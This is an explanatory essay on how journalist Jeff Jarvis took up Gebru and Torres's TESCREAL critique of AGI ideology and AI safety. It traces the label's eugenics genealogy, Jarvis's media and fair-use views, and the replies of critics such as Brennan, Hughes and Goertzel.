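# Jeff Jarvis's use of the TESCREAL critique against AI safety ideology

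## The TESCREAL label and the argument behind it, 2023 to 2024

Jeff Jarvis is an American journalist, blogger and retired journalism professor who argues that the press misreports artificial intelligence. He has borrowed the acronym TESCREAL to argue that the heads of AI companies and much of the AI safety movement share one ideology, partly descended from eugenics and backed by tech money. This argument would appeal to a media critic because, if the people who sell AI and the people who warn against it think alike, a reporter who quotes one of each has not presented opposing views.

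Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI systems, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, coined the acronym TESCREAL. It stands for seven movements that they treat as a single bundle: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They wanted to explain why several very well-funded companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. Gebru and Torres think that profit alone does not explain it.

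### The seven ideologies

Transhumanism holds that people can and should use technology to re-engineer their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman", meaning far longer-lived, more intelligent and perhaps equipped with new senses. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated companion to Gebru and Torres's paper, the biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957 and a movement formed around it in the late 1980s. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and treats the next three ideologies in the acronym as variations on it.

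Extropianism was the first organised version of transhumanism. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988 on a libertarian belief in boundless growth in intelligence and order, which they called "extropy", the imagined opposite of entropy. Singularitarianism, a term coined in 1991, adds the expectation that AI will start to improve itself and that change will then become too fast for humans to understand. In his bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil predicted that this would happen in 2045. Cosmism goes furthest. In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel looked forward to uploaded minds, travel to the stars and the engineering of space-time.

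Rationalism here means the outlook of the online community around LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the site in 2009 to help people reason better, and many of its members concluded that AI was the most important thing to reason about. Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of giving and working that do the most good. It became an organised movement in 2011 with the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, around the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and it first focused on global poverty. Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics, grew out of EA and got its name in 2017. In 2019, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defended a strong form that allows one to set aside an action's effects over the first hundred or even thousand years.

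Much of the later dispute concerns longtermist arithmetic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that the reachable universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people living in simulations. In another calculation, which Torres quotes in Truthdig, Bostrom takes a smaller number, 10⁵² lives, gives it a 1% chance of being right, and calculates the value of cutting existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Multiplying 10⁵² by 10⁻² and then by 10⁻²⁰ gives 10³⁰ expected lives. Bostrom describes the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is only 10²⁰, so he understated it. By this reasoning, any disaster that leaves the long-term future intact is tiny, and Bostrom once called such disasters "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

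### How the label arose

Torres knew the TESCREAL bundle from the inside. They encountered transhumanism in the mid-2000s and at first disliked it. Their second published paper was a critique, they told Sirius in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*. They nonetheless spent ten years in the movement, with much of their work on AI safety, they recalled to Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. They give three reasons for leaving in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 public conversation with Gebru. They had begun to read scholars who were not white men, found the population ethics underlying longtermism weaker than they had hoped, and studied utopian movements that turned violent.

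Gebru worked on algorithmic bias, founded the research institute DAIR, and says she lost her job at Google over her concerns about language models. For years she regarded people who wanted to save humanity from superintelligence as a fringe she could avoid. She told the same audience that by 2023 they were leading the field's funding and the work on its largest systems, and that she felt they were stopping her from doing her job. She approached Torres about a paper on eugenic thought in the AGI movement.

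The acronym began as shorthand in a draft. To introduce Bostrom alone, Gebru and Torres had to explain that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the singularity, was a close colleague of Goertzel's, had strong ties to Rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped found longtermism. Doing this for every name made the draft unmanageable, so Torres combined the ideologies' initials in rough order of appearance. Torres introduced the word to Twitter in a March 2023 thread. By the time the Truthdig essay came out that June, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had for a while listed "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

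That essay was part of *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, a Truthdig series that Torres curated. The series had opened in January with an article on a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996. Torres followed it with *Longtermism and Eugenics*, which traces longtermism back to the eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. So Torres was making the eugenics argument in print before the acronym was public.

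*The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence* appeared on 14 April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. The editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, had collected papers about power in AI that had trouble getting published elsewhere, and the contributors also reviewed one another's work. Metcalf told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had often found such papers too negative about the community or too generalising, and that the editors wanted to push back on that. He may be right about the reviewers, but publication in this issue doesn't show that hostile experts had tested the argument rigorously.

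### Why one bundle

According to Jaiswal (2025), whose *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarizes the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres drew on writings by leading figures in the push for AGI, investigative reporting on projects and their financial connections, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They find that the seven ideologies share ancestors and members, promise both paradise and apocalypse, contain discriminatory attitudes throughout, and have great influence in the tech industry. They also say that some of the industry's billionaires have paid for much of the work.

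The overlap in people is the best-documented part of the TESCREAL argument. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000 and later founded LessWrong. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Shane Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind.

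The idea that these movements share a creed is an inference from the people they have in common, and the term "TESCREAList" makes that inference look easier than it is. The Truthdig essay first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone with links to more than one of the ideologies. The second definition is far easier to meet. It would include a person who reads LessWrong and gives to malaria charities on an effective altruist's advice, but has no wish to live forever or leave Earth. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people at AI companies reject these visions or do not know how close they are to them, and say their claim is about the worldview driving the AI race. Critics such as Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, question whether such a broad label is informative.

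### From eugenics to AGI

The genealogy starts with Francis Galton, who published *Hereditary Genius* in 1869 and coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. The first wave of eugenics, as Gebru and Torres call it, tried to improve the human stock by encouraging the "fit" to have children and preventing the "unfit" from doing so. Some places backed it with law, including California, which ran a forced sterilisation programme from 1909 to 1979.

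Huxley supplies the next link. In his 1957 essay he wrote that humanity, by controlling the mechanisms of heredity, could "transcend itself", and from 1959 to 1962 he was president of the British Eugenics Society. Torres puts the thought behind the move this way: if selective breeding could produce the best possible human, why stop at human? Then came genetic engineering and the prospect of other technologies that could alter a person within one generation, with no need to steer a population's breeding over many. This is the second wave, and its defenders present enhancement as a personal choice. The usual name is "liberal eugenics", and Torres considers it uncontroversial that transhumanism is a form of it. (They also expect that a liberal programme would turn illiberal in practice.)

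The argument's last step connects to AGI through Goertzel. He and Cassio Pennachin edited the first book on AGI, in 2007, and his declared aim was "transhuman AGI". Gebru had long heard eugenic undertones in AI research, but she said in the Truthdig conversation that she was surprised to find the link so direct when she read Goertzel. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* states the paper's thesis that the framework of values behind much of the drive for AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition.

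Huxley did hold both commitments, and Goertzel did write those things, but the links in the chain differ in kind. Huxley passed on a word and an idea, while Goertzel is connected to today's companies mostly by shared vocabulary and acquaintance. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres names the Russian Cosmists of the nineteenth century as another root alongside eugenics. The whole line also passes through transhumanism, so the argument applies only to ideologies that are transhumanist. Gebru said in 2023 that the "REAL" part of the acronym (Rationalism, effective altruism, longtermism) does not have to be transhumanist, although longtermists seemed to her very much like transhumanists. She saw a habit of maximising some sort of utility across all seven ideologies, which suggests that what they have in common is utilitarianism, a tradition older than Galton.

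Ancestry by itself would prove little about anyone alive, a point the targets of the critique press hard. Gebru and Torres therefore argue that the old attitudes persist, and here they have quotations:

- In the 1996 email, sent to the Extropian mailing list, Bostrom asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He apologised in 2023 for the slur he had used, though not, Torres notes, for the claim.
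- In a 2002 paper Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among the existential risks, the worry being that less intellectually gifted people have more children.
- Leading longtermists have cited with approval Charles Murray, whom Gebru and Torres regard as a scientific racist.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism tried out a scoring system for people in the movement that, by the account of the former insider Carla Cremer, took points away for an IQ of 100 and awarded them only above 120.

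Some of this is ugly, and it comes from central figures and institutions. It is harder to say how common these attitudes are. Gebru and Torres call them "pervasive", but Torres describes their own first Truthdig article, one of the paper's sources here, as a catalogue of the more egregious cases. Such a catalogue can establish that prominent people held these views, but not what proportion of effective altruists or AI safety researchers do.

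### Doomers and accelerationists as one camp

Torres's boldest claim is that almost nobody would be talking about AGI now without the TESCREAL ideologies, though Torres was unsure whether the paper goes that far. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains half or less of what AI companies do. In Torres's account, DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all emerged from the TESCREAL movement; Legg and Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind because they already believed that superintelligence would be the pivotal event in history, and Google's money came later.

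This is a plausible account of how some founders came to the idea, and there is evidence for it. The counterfactual is much weaker. Globaia's own timeline includes the 1955 proposal that launched the field of artificial intelligence, which aimed to build machines capable of the most advanced human thinking. That goal predates the Extropy Institute by more than thirty years. A founder's reasons also don't necessarily explain why a company carries on once investors have put in billions.

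Because of this shared origin, Gebru and Torres count people who fear AGI and people who want to speed it up as one camp. They say both groups believe that superintelligent AI is coming and that, if it goes well, humanity will gain abundance and immortality and spread into space. The groups disagree about how likely it is to go badly. Andreessen, an accelerationist, puts the odds very low and calls developing AI a moral obligation. Yudkowsky, the best-known "doomer", thinks AGI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone, and has endorsed military strikes on data centres to delay it. The Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, stood between them. Torres told Hendrix that even the most extreme doomers want AGI as soon as possible and worry only that the world is not ready. Torres adds that Yudkowsky helped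 DeepMind get started and funded, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI credits him with drawing many people into AGI.

Gebru describes this history as a cycle and sees utopia and apocalypse as two sides of the same coin. In her account, Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Elon Musk warned of catastrophe, and in 2015 he co-founded OpenAI. In 2023 he signed the pause letter and then announced xAI "the next day", though Globaia puts the gap at three months.

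Yudkowsky and Andreessen belong in one camp if people are grouped by the future they hope for. But they want nearly opposite things from government this year, and a legislator has to choose between them on that basis. The theory also has trouble accounting for people who came to fear extinction by other routes. Gebru says that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in deep learning, were not in the TESCREAL bundle. She attributes their alarm to people they knew. Bengio had talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and a former student of Hinton's had co-founded OpenAI. She may be right, but this is conjecture about motive, and it leaves out the possibility that the two men found the arguments convincing.

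### "Safety" and the case for narrower systems

Gebru and Torres also argue that presenting AGI as a danger to humanity lets a company call itself an "AI safety" organisation while it builds unsafe products, centralises power and avoids answering for harm. In their view, talking about AI systems as if they were people helps too, because it draws attention away from the company. Globaia repeats two of the paper's examples. In one, Tegmark was asked about present harms such as biometric surveillance and replied that once everyone is extinct the other issues cease to matter. In the other, Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters.

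The wages and the quotation are real, but showing that extinction talk lets companies escape accountability would take further evidence, such as a regulator who held back or a legislature that dropped a labour or privacy rule in favour of one on extinction. Without such cases, the claim remains a reasonable suspicion about where attention goes.

The argument for their recommendation is stronger because it concerns testing. Engineers test a product against its intended use. AGI has no specific intended use, and its proponents do not agree on what it is. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", while Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, describe a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment. If a system is supposed to perform any task, nobody can write tests that would show what it should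 and should not do. One of the paper's examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised as able to summarise academic papers and solve maths problems, among other things. Meta withdrew the public demo after three days, by which time users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism.

Gebru and Torres ask researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead, and Jaiswal reads them as saying that trying to build a system for everything is inherently unsafe. This argument does not depend on any premise about Huxley or the Extropians, so a reader can reject the genealogy and accept the engineering advice. Burrell, the issue's co-editor, told Hendrix that she took the paper to favour systems such as a tool that only diagnoses disease, whose makers have a much better chance of understanding and controlling what it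 does.

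## How Jarvis came to the label, 2023 to early 2026

Jarvis had a theory of why journalists get new technology wrong before he adopted the term TESCREAL for what AI executives believe. He came to that theory as a journalist and media executive. He founded Entertainment Weekly at Time Inc., and according to Stony Brook University he was also Sunday editor of the New York Daily News and president of Advance.net, the online arm of a large publisher. In 2005 he became the first professor at the City University of New York's new journalism school.

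When Jarvis announced his retirement from the school in 2023, he said he had helped raise about $53 million for its programs. The donors included Facebook, Google, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Craigslist founder Craig Newmark. He added that no technology company had paid him. These gifts are no reason to dismiss his views on AI, or those of AI safety researchers whose salaries come from tech fortunes.

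### Print, competition and moral panic

Jarvis set out his theory in *Gibberish from the machine*, a 2023 essay for the German magazine Stern that he reprinted among his *Posts about artificial intelligence*. He argues that print led people to think of news and creative work as "content", a commodity that fills a product, and that journalists came to believe their value lies in making it. The internet then let people whom the media had ignored publish their own work, and large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, now produce fluent prose in seconds. In his account, writers lose their special status and publishers lose readers and advertising.

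Jarvis thinks this is one reason for the hostile coverage of AI. He calls the coverage a moral panic, meaning exaggerated alarm about a threat to society, and groups it with earlier panics over films, television, comic books, rock lyrics and video games.

News publishers do have a commercial conflict of interest in covering AI. When Jarvis testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI and journalism in January 2024, the other witnesses were lobbyists for the newspaper, magazine and broadcasting industries and the head of a magazine company. By his account, all of them wanted AI companies to pay for any media content they use. That shows what publishers want, but not that it shapes what their reporters write. Jarvis's evidence that the alarm is exaggerated is also narrow. He cites a 2020 study which found that no American age group averaged more than a minute a day on fake news, but the study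 predates ChatGPT and concerns only one of the feared harms. A list of past panics that came to nothing also can't show whether the present fear is justified, because that depends on what the technology can do.

Jarvis supported AI only for some uses. He went to the court hearing of Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer who had filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT invented, and he used the story to warn editors against letting language models write news. He gave Microsoft and Google the same advice about search. But he blamed the lawyers, who had not checked the citations, more than ChatGPT. He liked AI for translation, for summarising a reporter's research and for helping people who find writing intimidating.

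He also thinks the internet is at a very early stage, and wrote that it has reached the equivalent of about 1480 in the history of print. The printed book took about fifty years to get title pages and page numbers, the newspaper and the modern novel arrived around 1600, and copyright came only in 1710.

### "Artificial General Bullshit"

Late in 2023 Jarvis attended a World Economic Forum meeting on AI governance and wrote about it in *Artificial General Bullshit*. According to a reader's notes on the site MyHub.ai, he knew he "was in the right place" when someone brought up AGI and the others quickly dismissed it. He called AGI bullshit and suggested that large language models "might prove to be a parlor trick".

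Jarvis's parlor trick remark has aged badly. In May 2026 he and the technology journalist Jason Howell covered Anthropic's Project Glasswing on *AI Inside*, their weekly podcast. The project had used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in some of the world's most important software. Jarvis's complaint about AGI has held up better, since a system can be extremely capable while people still disagree about what "general" means.

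Jarvis also wrote in the essay that a machine trained to imitate human language is "fundamentally unsafe", and added, "See: print." Gebru and Torres have a similar worry and ask engineers to build narrower systems. Jarvis concluded that nobody can guarantee safety, so society will have to keep discussing the technology and adjusting to it, as it did with the printing press.

TESCREAL does not appear in the MyHub.ai notes, which record an attack on the idea of AGI and contain little about the people who believe in it.

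### Taking up the acronym

Jarvis's earliest known use of the acronym is in ConnectSafely's *How to Dodge Techno and Moral Panics*, a podcast interview with Larry Magid published on 15 March 2024. They probably recorded it in January, because Jarvis says he was at the Senate "the other day". He may have used the acronym earlier on This Week in Google, another podcast where he talked about technology.

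Magid asked why Sam Altman of OpenAI would sign a letter calling AI an existential threat, if not to discourage competition. Jarvis replied by recommending the work of Torres and Gebru, and described TESCREAL as a bunch of "faux philosophies" that motivate people like Altman and Musk. He named transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and spoke mostly about longtermism. He said longtermists think they owe more to 10⁵⁸ possible future people than to anyone alive, and think they should have money and power because they are the smartest people to decide on the future's behalf. The number comes from Bostrom, but the claim about being the smartest is Jarvis's own interpretation and does not follow from the definition of longtermism.

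He then turned to what the executives get out of it, which he said was part ego, part control of resources, and part marketing. The marketing consists of an executive announcing that he has made a tool powerful enough to destroy mankind, promising not to let that happen, and asking the public to put him in charge. A government that accepts this will let only the big companies build AI. Economists call this regulatory capture, because the rules serve the firms they should restrain.

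This answer differs from Gebru and Torres's argument. Torres thinks the founders' beliefs matter at least as much as profit, while Jarvis said the philosophies are in the end "about power and money". If he is right, they work more like advertising than a creed, and their origins hardly matter. His answer also does not mention eugenics, which is central to the paper Gebru and Torres published that April.

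The marketing theory does not easily explain Yudkowsky, who has no AI product to sell and wants development shut down. A shutdown would ruin the companies that his warnings supposedly advertise. Jarvis mentioned him and put Andreessen's demand for maximum speed at the other extreme, but he attributed both positions to "male ego and testosterone". That explains very little about why the two men disagree.

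By May, AI Inside was regularly covering arguments about catastrophic risk. The notes to one episode link to Jarvis's reaction to a paper on AI risk in the journal Science, a post whose URL includes "demote the doomsters". The notes from a week later list SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, as a "really bad AI bill with big impact on open-source".

Torres came on the show on 3 July. The published description of AI Inside's *The TESCREAL FAQ (with Émile P. Torres)* (2024) lists the acronym and its parts, the relation to AGI, the differences between doomers and accelerationists, and the connection with eugenics. So by that summer Jarvis had met the whole argument, including the part missing from his answer to Magid. The description presents the ideologies as "driving the push toward AGI", which is the very claim that critics dispute. A list of topics cannot show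 which points he accepted or questioned in conversation, but it names no other guest who might have argued back. (Goertzel, whose writings carry much of the argument from eugenics to AGI, has been a guest on the show too.)

Jarvis's 2024 book, *The Web We Weave*, grew out of his older argument about the media. When he announced his retirement in 2023, he had already submitted the manuscript, which he described as a book about the internet and the media's moral panic over it and over AI. He told Magid that the book was ultimately a defence of the internet as a means of speech.

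The acronym was still in use on the show in May 2025, when Howell and Jarvis interviewed the critics Emily Bender and Alex Hanna about their book *The AI Con* (*Emily Bender & Alex Hanna*, 2025). The billing listed "TESCREAL Terrors" along with Big Tech hype and real-world harms. Jarvis was by now hearing the argument from several people in the same circle. Bender had written the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models with Gebru and others, and Hanna works at DAIR, Gebru's institute.

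### Fair use and liability

Unlike many who use the word TESCREAL, Jarvis wants AI companies to have wide freedom to train their models. In 2023 he told the US Copyright Office that it was hard to see how reading and learning from text to produce something transformative would not be fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He pointed out that journalists read and reuse one another's work every day. Early American newspapers had "scissors editors" who cut stories out of other papers, and the Post Office Act of 1792 let papers mail one another free copies for this purpose.

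His other reasons concern the public more than the companies. He fears that if models can learn only from free material, they will learn from the worst of it, because so much reliable reporting is behind paywalls. Compulsory licensing would also favour companies that can afford lawyers and licences over newcomers and open-source projects. He does distinguish training from output, and told the senators that there is a fair discussion to have about an application that quotes paywalled text.

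Jarvis's analogy with journalists is weaker than he suggests. A reporter who rewrites a rival's story produces one more story, while a company that trains on a newspaper's archive may sell a product that replaces the newspaper for many readers. Jarvis concedes that a machine does not literally read or have rights, but the difference in scale remains even without the metaphor. That difference matters for fair use because American courts consider the effect on the market for the original work.

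Jarvis again draws on the history of print when he discusses liability. Authorities first punished printers for what they printed, then booksellers, and finally authors. Jarvis told the Senate subcommittee that he opposed removing generative AI from Section 230, the American law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users say. In his account of the hearing, he compares holding a model's maker liable for everything people do with it to blaming the printing press. He thinks responsibility generally lies with the user, though sometimes it may lie with the company that built the application. His example is Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, who got bogus legal citations from Google's Bard. Jarvis allows that Google may have misled Cohen by placing Bard next to search, but notes that Cohen still used the output without checking it.

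A press, however, reproduces words that somebody else wrote. Bard generated the false citations, and Cohen had not asked for false ones. The analogy works when a person instructs a model to write a libel, but much less well for errors that nobody requested.

Jarvis differs most from Gebru and Torres here, because his rule would leave the maker of a model answerable for less. They object to talk of superintelligence largely because it helps companies avoid answering for the harm their products do. Jarvis also considers such talk a distraction, and he wrote after the hearing that AI companies had rushed their services to market without enough research into harm.

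Jarvis can still reject the AI makers' ideology without contradicting himself. He thinks of AI as a tool like the press, whose users work out over generations what it is for. A company head who expects to bring about superintelligence and asks for the authority to manage it is claiming the right to decide its purpose for the builders. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter had already made Jarvis wary of owners. He told Magid that it taught everyone the danger of handing public discourse to a company that "a single narcissist" can take over. His remedy was open-source software and federated networks, which run on many independently owned servers. So he wants more people to have AI and companies to have less control over it, and the TESCREAL critique gives him a reason to distrust executives who say that only they can handle it safely.

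### LeCun and the case for specialised AI

In early 2026 Jarvis found an AI developer he agreed with. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and founder of AMI Labs, published a paper with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv against making general intelligence the goal. In his post *Rethinking intelligence*, Jarvis calls the paper excellent and calls AGI "BS for short".

As Jarvis reports it, the paper argues that human intelligence is not general either, since each person is good at some things and hopeless at others. It also argues that a system that concentrates on a limited set of tasks should beat one that tries to learn everything, because a fixed energy budget E spread evenly over n tasks leaves only E/n for each, and that share shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun also thinks that specialisation lets a system's makers keep it safe by limiting what it does. Jarvis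 contrasts this with the "AI boys" who expect to create a "God machine" that they cannot contain.

The energy argument assumes that learning one task does little to help with others. That assumption fits large language models poorly, because the same training on text helps them translate, summarise and write code. Most people also define AGI as covering a wide range of mental work, not an infinite number of tasks.

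LeCun's doubts about language models are separate from his objection to generality, and people who want AGI can share them. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both he and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind denied that large language models were a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. Torres nonetheless traces DeepMind to the TESCREAL movement, so a person can be sceptical of today's models and still belong to it.

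LeCun's preference for specialised systems brings Jarvis close to Gebru and Torres's engineering advice. They reason that testers need to know what a product is for. Their argument is stronger than LeCun's because it would still apply if a general system outperformed every specialised one.

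## Answers from those criticized, 2023 to 2026

Jarvis took his account of what AI executives believe largely from Gebru and Torres, so objections to their work apply to his too. Those who object have addressed Gebru and Torres, or critics of effective altruism in general, and none appears to have answered Jarvis by name.

### One bundle or seven movements

Brennan, writing in the magazine Asterisk in 2024, grants that the label has a use, because Yudkowsky and Andreessen want opposite things from AI policy but share assumptions that most people don't. Both think that human minds are not unique, that AI will greatly influence the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose common ground would be obvious to a medieval peasant. An outsider to Silicon Valley may need something like TESCREAL,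 just as the peasant would need the term "liberal democracy" to follow American politics.

Brennan objects that Torres infers the beliefs of everyone in a conversation from the conversation's premises. An effective altruist can accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. The label may describe a debate correctly and still reveal little about any one person in it, just as knowing that a country is a liberal democracy doesn't reveal how a given senator will vote.

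James Hughes, a democratic socialist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh objected from the left in 2023. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they argued that the label lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets and called the theory behind it a conspiracy theory. That October, Torres told Sirius that transhumanists do vary and named Hughes as an example, but considered his influence minor beside Bostrom's. Torres wanted the term to "gesture at the worst aspects" of these movements and thought those aspects had become the most influential. Torres also accepted that many people in Silicon Valley would not call themselves transhumanists or longtermists, but said their worldview still looks a lot like longtermism.

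This reply preserves the label, but critics can prove much less with it. If TESCREAL refers to the worst strands of seven movements, belonging to one of the movements is weak evidence that a person holds those views.

Torres also told Sirius that TESCREALism means the same thing as the "tech right", a term Torres took from the far-right writer Richard Hanania. That equation looks poor in 2026, when the tech right and effective altruists are opponents, at least on regulation. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, and describes a campaign against them by Trump administration officials. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of their "sanctimonious rhetoric". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, places organisations tied to effective altruism in a "Doomer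 Industrial Complex" that wants tougher AI regulation, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

Ben Goertzel is a harder case for the TESCREAL bundle, because Gebru and Torres rely on him for both cosmism and the link from eugenics to AGI, yet he attacks longtermism, another part of the bundle. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the AI labs' software might kill everyone. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) replied that Coxon had been an effective altruist before he worked on a frontier model, and that his resignation was part of an organised media strategy. Goertzel also wrote that once longtermists count trillions of future minds, those minds outweigh the eight billion people alive now, and that the fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried and his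 colleagues used this as an excuse to hurt people in the present.

Goertzel's argument is very nearly Torres's own. Gebru and Torres could answer that Goertzel still wants AGI and disagrees with the effective altruists only about how dangerous it is. That disagreement would explain his impatience with calls to slow down, but not his hostility to letting future beings outweigh living ones, the moral premise Torres attacks most.

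In the same month, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks criticized utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce. In *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026), he writes that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. This partly supports Gebru and Torres, because a safety researcher is saying that people inside the companies hold something like the posthuman vision. But it also undercuts their claim that people who fear AGI and people who race towards it want the same future, since Hendrycks fears extinction partly because he rejects that future.

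### Thought experiments and small probabilities

Brennan suspects that Torres's real objection is to analytic ethics, the branch of philosophy that tests moral principles on invented cases. Yudkowsky once argued that torturing one person would be better than letting dust specks get in the eyes of more people than there are atoms in the universe. Torres treats this argument as a sign of danger. Brennan answers that philosophy classes are full of repugnant cases, such as whether to save one child or ten embryos from a fire, and that philosophers use them to find where people's intuitions conflict with their stated principles.

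Brennan admits that effective altruists, unlike most ethicists, act on some of their conclusions. They call refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion "getting off the crazy train", but they can't agree on a principle for when to do it. Brennan finds this awkward but thinks it healthier than following every argument to the end, and says that Torres has found little evidence of anyone doing that.

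The answer to Bostrom's arithmetic about minuscule reductions in risk is better. People who reorganise their lives around AI risk mostly don't think the risk is minuscule. They expect powerful AI within decades and think it could well go wrong. A policy that cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, counting only the eight billion people now alive, which is enough to make it worth doing without including 10⁵² digital people.

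Brennan also says that the real disagreement is factual and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it", which is too strong. Someone who counts 10⁵² future lives will still favour work on AI risk if the probability turns out to be a millionth of what they thought, while someone who counts only the living might switch to work on malaria. So the philosophy affects how much a person's priorities depend on the evidence. Brennan replies that big funders spread their money over both kinds of cause, which can be checked against their grants.

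Brennan also accuses Torres of utopianism. Torres has called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and Brennan asks what would happen to premature babies and people on ventilators. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research too, and Brennan doubts that any government could enforce one without threatening force. Torres had told Sirius that the people in their circle want "good technology, not bad technology", including advanced devices for people who can't walk. Even if Torres is wrong about all of this, the seven movements could still form a bundle.

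### Eugenics and the genetic fallacy

Brennan's essay does not address the eugenics charge. The obvious answer to it is that an argument from ancestry commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it. Francis Galton developed the statistics of correlation while studying heredity, but calculating a correlation today does not make a cancer researcher a eugenicist. Similarly, Julian Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society has no bearing on whether AGI is possible or would be dangerous.

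Goertzel's attack on Coxon has the same problem. He cites a $20,159 scholarship that Coxon received in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The figure is second-hand, and Goertzel calls it "online gossip at this point". Even if it is exact, a past scholarship from an effective altruist foundation does not make Coxon's warning less likely to be true.

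Still, the history matters if the public is asked to treat Coxon as a witness. His resignation is weaker evidence about Anthropic if he was convinced before he arrived than if he changed his mind because of what he saw inside the company.

A claim's origin can bear on trust when listeners can't check the claim. Anyone can redo Bostrom's multiplication, but nobody can check the 1% chance he assigns to 10⁵² future lives, so people who accept it are relying on his judgement. They also rely on judgement when they accept someone's view of which human traits count as improvements. It is then fair to ask what that person thinks of people with low IQs or disabilities, and the history of eugenics is a good reason to ask. This version of Gebru and Torres's argument avoids the genetic fallacy, though it can justify only suspicion.

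Defenders of enhancement also answer that eugenics was evil because it was coercive, whereas a couple who screen their embryos are choosing for their own family. Bostrom takes this position in his 2023 apology for his racist email, where he rejects eugenics as most people understand the word but favours letting parents use genetic screening.

Torres is less opposed to heritable gene editing than their language about eugenics suggests. They told Sirius it could be permissible in some circumstances to prevent horrific diseases. They fear it would lead to enhancement, where someone has to decide which changes make a person better. Torres expects Bostrom's idea of "better" to differ from theirs and to be ableist. They cite disability scholars who distinguish an inability from a disability. Nobody can fly, but that isn't a disability, because society doesn't expect people to fly. On this view,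 a better-designed society would remove many disabilities without changing anyone's body, and some disabled people do not want a world with no one like them in it. Sirius, a long-time associate of the transhumanists, was uneasy about this and asked where the line is.

Embryo screening by choice is very different from forced sterilisation, and anyone who equates them is wrong. But parental consent doesn't settle which traits are worth having. If most parents feel the same pressure to have clever, tall children, their separate choices could produce the population a eugenicist would have planned. Torres's distinction between treatment and enhancement is also blurred, because a gene edit that protects a healthy child from an infection both prevents disease and gives the child an ability that other people lack.

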